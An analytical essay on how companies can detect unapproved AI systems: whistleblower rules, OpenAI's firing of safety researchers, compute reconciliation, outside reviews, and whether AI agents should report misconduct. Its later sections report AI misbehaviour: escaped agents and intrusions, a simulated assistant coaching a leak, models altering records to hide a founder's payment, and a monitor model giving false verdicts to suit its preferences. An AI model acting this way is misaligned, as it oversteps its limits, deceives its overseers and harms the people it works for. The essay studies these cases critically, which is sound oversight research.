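| Protection for the reporter | A federal ban on reprisals | A company ban on retaliation, with discipline up to dismissal for offenders | A ban on retaliation, with fines of up to $10,000 and a right to sue |
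| Outside inspection | Inspectors general and Congress | Outside evaluators, on terms the company agrees | The state receives reports but has no clear power to order changes |

The difference in the inspection row matters most when a company's leaders are hiding something. A Navy inspector general or a congressional committee can ask questions that a ship's captain would prefer not to answer, but outside evaluators of AI companies can examine only what the company allows.

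### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows that the line between reporting a concern and breaking a confidentiality rule can be uncertain. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. It suspected them of giving information about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, but did not accuse them of running a hidden system.

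*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. Greenblatt was helping METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new OpenAI model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. A week later, the company called all three into separate, simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

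OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had made public, in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

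The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. In a letter reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three warned that what the company said about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement.

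Wang says OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself, but did not publicly explain what the problem was. If her account is complete, she lost her job over something she had reported herself, and other staff may hesitate to admit similar mistakes. The Navy's rule on arrests avoids this by barring commanders from using a sailor's report as evidence of the underlying offence.

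Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing trade secrets or employees' private information. But the company both accused the researchers and judged them, and it has not disclosed the evidence. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. That record is a reason to be suspicious of the company, but it doesn't establish what the researchers did.

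The case also shows a gap in protection for employees who speak to outside evaluators. OpenAI treats the use of unapproved communication channels as possible misconduct, and its policy protects outside reports made to government bodies. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general and to federal authorities, among others. METR is not a government body, so an employee who gave its evaluators information that the company had not cleared would have little protection, even if the information was important for safety.

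The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has since given METR's staff access similar to an employee's and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as the design of its models. This gives Anthropic's employees a clearer idea of what they may discuss, though it also lets the company decide which subjects to exclude.

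### Should AI companies adopt military rules?

The main argument for a duty to report is that it changes bystanders' incentives. The Pellworth engineer who noticed K4 had nothing to gain by reporting it and might have lost friends. A duty to report would have given the engineer an excuse, since colleagues could hardly resent someone for doing what the job required.

Whether fear of punishment is enough to make the engineer report depends on how likely the company is to learn that the engineer knew. Suppose reporting would do the engineer 10 points of harm through damaged relationships, and the penalty for silence would do 40 (both figures are invented). If the company has a 20% chance of finding out, the expected harm from silence is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the engineer stays quiet. At 30% it is 12, so the engineer reports. Good independent records raise the chance of discovery, so a duty to report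 works better in a company that keeps them.

Once members of a group have broken the same duty, it can give them a shared reason to stay silent. Suppose the engineer hesitates for two months. Reporting now means admitting to the delay, so the engineer would lose the original 10 points plus the 40-point penalty, or 50, compared with an expected loss of 12 for staying silent. A harsher penalty makes this worse. If the company instead promised not to punish late reports, the loss from reporting would fall back to 10 and the engineer would again have a reason to speak. But if the company always forgave lateness, people would have little reason to report promptly, so it could limit forgiveness to those who come forward before anyone asks.

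The military cases show that strict rules don't prevent concealment. On the Manchester, two chiefs who knew of the network but were not otherwise involved stayed silent despite their duty to report it, and Article 107 applied to the US officers who admitted routine false reporting. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason, since the known penalties on the Manchester were mostly light. These cases don't prove the rules are useless, because a breach reported on the first day would rarely lead to a published inquiry. No one has compared similar units, or similar companies, with and without a duty to report.

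AI companies also have a reason to be more careful than a navy about making reports compulsory. Their researchers need to argue about whether a model is dangerous and whether a test was good enough, often before anyone knows the answer. If they had to report every possible safety violation, a colleague's half-formed doubt might become a disciplinary matter, and people would be less willing to share doubts. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. His evidence is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but his claim is plausible given the reasons employees in other industries give for keeping quiet.

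Military discipline also comes with legal safeguards that most companies lack. Serianne challenged the rule he had broken and won. Castillo lost, but only after two appeals courts had considered her arguments. An at-will employee in the United States may never learn the exact accusation. A broad duty to report would give executives another reason to dismiss a critic, who has probably failed to report a minor breach at some point. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. A company that made internal reports compulsory would therefore need to protect the people making them. The figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most whistleblowers report internally first.

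A narrower duty would avoid many of these problems. Staff would have to report any AI system or large computing job that they knew was running without the required approval, and answer truthfully if an authorised person asked about it. Whether the Pellworth panel approved K4 is a matter of fact, so requiring staff to report a missing approval would not interfere with arguments about how safe K4 is. The company could borrow the Navy's rule on arrests and promise not to use a person's own report against them, but could still act on logs and other evidence. It would need to extend this protection to contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

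Even this duty would do little about a dishonest chief executive unless staff could report directly to the board or a regulator. Article 1137 has the same weakness. It requires sailors to report to a superior authority, and on the Manchester many of them would naturally have turned to Marrero, the senior enlisted leader.

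## Checking reports against independent records

A leader who has heard a rumour about a hidden system needs more than a denial, because a false denial sounds the same as an honest one. She needs evidence that would look different if the system existed, such as a search of the logs or an account of where the company's compute went. How much she learns from a check depends on how likely it is to find a real system, which she may not know.

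### How much a denial is worth

Suppose Pellworth's head of security hears that a team is running an unapproved model, and puts the chance that the rumour is true at 30%. She asks the team's leader, who denies it. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, compares how often she would hear a denial if the system existed with how often she would hear one if it didn't. Assume that guilty staff deny it 95% of the time and innocent staff always do. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

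Out of 1,000 such rumours, 300 would be true, and 285 of the guilty teams would deny them. The other 700 would be false, and all 700 innocent teams would deny them. She would therefore hear 985 denials, of which 285 would be lies:

P(system exists | denial) = (0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.285 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 28.9%

The denial lowers her estimate by about one percentage point. She should still ask, because 15 of the 300 guilty teams would admit to having the system and no innocent team would. If guilty teams lied only half the time, a denial would be stronger evidence, lowering the chance that the system exists to 17.6%. A penalty for false answers could therefore help honest staff, because leaders would have more reason to believe them.

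Questioning more people helps if they answer independently. If each of six guilty team members would deny unauthorised use 80% of the time, regardless of what the others said, six denials would lower the chance that it happened to about 10%. But if the six have agreed on a story, their denials provide no more evidence than one would, and the person asking can't easily tell whether they have.

### What a search adds

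The head of security could search the company's machines instead of relying on the denial. Suppose the search would find a real system 80% of the time and would raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is none. Across the same 1,000 rumours, it would miss 60 of the 300 real systems and correctly find nothing in 665 of the other 700 cases. After a clean result, the chance that a system exists would be 60 ÷ 725, or 8.3%. If the search would find a real system only 10% of the time, it would miss 270 of them, and the chance after a clean result would be 270 ÷ 935, or 28.9%, the same as after the denial.

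| Evidence | How often she would see it if the system exists | How often if it doesn't | Chance that the system exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 30% |
| A denial | 95% | 100% | 28.9% |
| A clean result from the good search | 20% | 95% | 8.3% |
| A clean result from the poor search | 90% | 95% | 28.9% |
| An alarm from the good search | 80% | 5% | 87.3% |
| An alarm from the poor search | 10% | 5% | 46.2% |

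Both searches might take a week and produce the same reassuring memo, so leaders also need to ask what each search could have found. Repeating a search adds little if it misses the same places each time, as the Manchester captain's three searches did. A company can estimate its detection rate by having someone run harmless test jobs without telling the searchers, then counting how many the searchers find.

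In 2026, Anthropic found that a search of its transcripts had missed an incident, though the search was for the actions of AI models, not deception by staff. A configuration error had connected some of its cybersecurity tests to the real internet, while the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, and in July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked and found a fourth case.

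Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found all four known cases again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases suggests that the search works, but it is weaker evidence that the search would catch incidents unlike those four. Anthropic was also using its own model to review its own models' behaviour. An outsider's request for documents had led to the discovery of the fourth case before METR reviewed anything.

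Good records are also of little use until someone looks at them. OpenAI's agents escaped around 9 July 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI's staff didn't connect the intrusion to their own tests until they found evidence in system logs on the weekend of 18 July, about ten days after the escape.

### Accounting for compute

A company can look for hidden use without suspecting anyone by reconciling its compute, which means comparing the chip-hours it had with those it can explain. For example, a company with 10,000 chips has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If approved jobs used 6.6 million and the chips were idle for 0.45 million, 0.15 million remain unexplained. That is equivalent to about 208 chips running continuously all month.

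The three figures should come from sources that the research teams don't control. The finance department can count the chips from purchase records or a cloud provider's invoices, and the hardware can record when each chip is idle. The list of jobs comes from the software that assigns work to chips, and someone outside the research teams has to match each job to an approval.

A gap of 208 chips could have causes other than a hidden system. Jobs crash and are run again. Some chips may be under repair but still appear in the inventory, and others may be reserved for a job that hasn't started. The two sets of records may also have different month-end cutoffs. Safety monitoring can use a lot of compute too. At OpenAI it adds roughly 20% to the compute of the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). At that rate,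 monitoring 750,000 chip-hours of jobs would use another 150,000 chip-hours, and forgetting to count them would produce the entire gap in the example.

These errors hide small uses. Pellworth's data team uses 640 chip-hours a night, or 19,200 in 30 nights. In a company with 10,000 chips, that is less than 0.3% of the total. A 1% error in the figure for approved jobs would be 66,000 chip-hours, more than three times the team's use. Company-wide reconciliation would therefore be very unlikely to reveal K4, even if everyone did the sums honestly.

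The check works better on smaller units. If the data team has its own cluster of 200 chips, which supplies 144,000 chip-hours a month, the K4 runs take up 13% of it. Following the gap over several months also helps, because random errors tend to rise and fall while a regular hidden job keeps adding to the gap. But at the largest companies, even a small percentage is a lot of compute. For the hypothetical company with 500,000 chips, a gap of the same proportion would be over 10,000 chips, about twice as many as the secret group in that example diverted.

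Reconciliation also can't show whether people used an approved job for its approved purpose. For that, someone has to examine the job itself, which is easier if every job has a known owner. OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026, could provide this. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job has its own identifier, that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces any output, and that models stop if Control Room fails. A job in which the model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

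OpenAI also checks constantly for models running outside Control Room, because a central register can't list a job that never contacted it. These checks provide something close to an independent record of what research teams do, though not of what executives do. Many other organisations have much less evidence to check reports against. Lowenstein Sandler observes that far fewer organisations keep records of which agents are running than keep lists of what they use AI for.

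### How hidden wrongdoing usually comes to light

In ACFE's 2026 study, tips uncovered 43% of fraud cases and account reconciliation about 5%. But reconciliation found its cases sooner, after a median of 8 months, compared with 12 for tips. The median was 7 months for automated transaction monitoring and 18 for external audit. When the organisation first learned of a fraud from the police, it had typically lasted two years. Reconciliation would not necessarily have caught the other frauds faster, since it may just be good at finding the kinds that leave a discrepancy in the accounts.

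The median duration of fraud across all cases was 12 months. A third of cases ended within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years. Organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Many people didn't use a formal channel, and when they told someone directly, they most often chose their own supervisor (32%), which works badly when the supervisor is involved in the fraud.

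Groups caused larger losses than individuals but weren't caught any sooner. About half of the cases involved more than one person. The median loss was $55,000 for one person, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more, but the median duration was 12 months in all three categories. If each member had an independent chance of talking, larger groups should have been exposed earlier. ACFE suggests that people working together are better at getting round controls, which may cancel out the greater risk that someone talks. Many accomplices were also suppliers or customers, so their colleagues would have been outside the organisation.

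The sample has serious limits. ACFE surveyed certified fraud examiners between July and September 2025, and could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. Each examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, so the study leaves out most small cases. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The study therefore also leaves out frauds that nobody detected or solved, which may have lasted much longer than 12 months.

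The study also applies only loosely to AI companies. Only 15 of the cases in its breakdown of losses came from research and development departments, and 74 from IT. It defines fraud as involving personal enrichment, so it would cover someone who mined cryptocurrency on company chips but not a team that used an unapproved model to meet a deadline. Colleagues can sometimes spot a fraudster by an expensive new car, and 39% of the fraudsters in the study lived beyond their means, but a team that ran K4 to finish on time would have no extra money to spend.

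### Outside reviews of what companies say

A company can describe a careful approval process without showing outsiders that every model went through it. The process that OpenAI set out in November 2026 matters most when a model moves from research to staff use. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can then give the model access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. After that move, OpenAI relies more on live monitoring and on alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation is difficult.

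An honest review can still miss a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company gave to a limited group of employees. Their use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It could do this only because it knew who was using the model. The pause might not have reached a team running a copy in secret.

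Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company reviews models before staff use them and how it monitors that use. In an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

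Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. An outsider who sees only a company's own report can test the report's reasoning but can't check whether it omits a system its writers didn't know about.

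For the next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic also shared extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. The two reviews covered different subjects, so better access may not explain why the second disagreed with the company on a specific point. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report, with an appendix listing the differences, so readers can see how its judgement changed.

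OpenAI has begun to let reviewers work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one claim they will test is that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

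The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm it. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

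Assessors who are studying a model can run their own tests, so these restrictions may do little harm. The restrictions matter much more when assessors are looking for a system that staff have hidden. If tips are as important in AI companies as they are in fraud cases, the most useful person for an assessor to meet may be an engineer who isn't on the list. That engineer is unlikely to come forward if the assessor has to tell the company first. None of these reviews was designed to find hidden use by staff, so they can't show that there is none.

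### Should AI systems report misconduct?

AI agents increasingly do work, such as starting computing jobs or reviewing code, that could let them notice an unapproved system. Fear of losing friendships or a career is among the main reasons people keep quiet, and an agent has neither to lose. If an agent had told the right person about K4 on the first night, Pellworth could have avoided weeks of hidden use. But recent tests suggest that today's models are too inconsistent for a company to rely on them to report unapproved use.

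*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in July, describes a simulated cover-up at the company. Claude Opus 4.5 played an office assistant called Atlas, and another AI model played its colleagues. Atlas was instructed to do the right thing even when that was hard. It found test results suggesting that a new model was much easier to trick into breaking its safety rules than Anthropic was about to claim. Atlas raised the matter with the head of evaluations, then the team's manager, then the company's leaders. A fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, finally told it that the release would go ahead, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026).

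Atlas accepted the decision at first. Then the model was released, the head of evaluations resigned and the old results disappeared from a shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the company's system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher, and explained how she could take it outside the company. She was afraid of losing her job, and Atlas told her it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. It helped her word an innocent-looking question, which she posted where researchers from other companies would see it. The simulated colleagues had instructions never to suggest a leak, so the idea came from Atlas.

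Leaks by the models themselves were rare. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models, and in 9 of the 260 runs the model sent confidential information outside the company without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did so most often, in 3 of its 20 runs. These figures exclude coaching of the kind Jenny received, which the researchers couldn't reliably score automatically. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates don't predict what happens in ordinary offices. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can arrange such scenarios to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present AI as dangerous.

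In another simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In 13 of 20 runs, it created or altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him. In other runs, it refused to send investors a misleading notice, or warned them from his laptop after he had told it to stop. An employer couldn't treat the lack of a report from such a model as a sign that nothing was wrong.

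AI systems that check the work of others can also give false verdicts because of their own preferences. The researchers showed models transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked only whether that AI had followed the instruction. When they said that the correct answer would help to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86% of the time. When they reversed the stated consequence, the figure fell to 17%. A stricter definition of compliance cut the 86% to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to answer, which the person relying on it can at least see.

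A false accusation could seriously harm an innocent employee. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a web page about a real unsolved murder and sent in an invented tip. The model was only demonstrating how to fill in web forms. The message ended up in a spam folder, but a model can evidently produce a plausible accusation that has no basis.

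Even an accurate system would flag many innocent people if violations were rare. Suppose an AI monitor checks 10,000 jobs a month, of which 5 are unauthorised, and it reports 80% of those and wrongly reports 1% of the rest (invented figures again). The company would receive 4 correct reports and about 100 false ones, so fewer than 4% would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 29%. A report from such a system justifies looking up the job's approval, but not questioning someone's honesty.

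An assistant that looks for misconduct also has to read many messages and files, and it will see medical problems, complaints about managers and tentative doubts about safety. Employees who know this may stop writing frankly where it can read, or move their work to personal AI tools that the company can't see. As the founder's laptop shows, a model that leaks private information by mistake also can't undo the leak.

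The published rules for these models already discourage independent whistleblowing. OpenAI instructs its models to refuse to help with wrongdoing but not to enforce law or morality. Anthropic instructs Claude to prefer cautious steps, such as raising a concern or declining to continue. The case for going further was unusually strong in the cover-up scenario, because the concern was legitimate and the leaders had rejected it. Lynch still considered the scenario an example of AI out of control, and asked who would be accountable for a leak nobody had ordered.

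A narrower role for the agent would keep most of the benefit. It could refuse to start a job that has no approval on file, record the refusal where the team can't edit it, and answer truthfully when an authorised person asks. It could also send a named reviewer the job's identifier and a note that the approval is missing, without searching anyone's messages or guessing at motives. The reviewer would check the approval records before contacting the team, and the team would see what the agent had sent. The board would also have to receive a copy of each report, in case the hidden project belonged to the chief executive.
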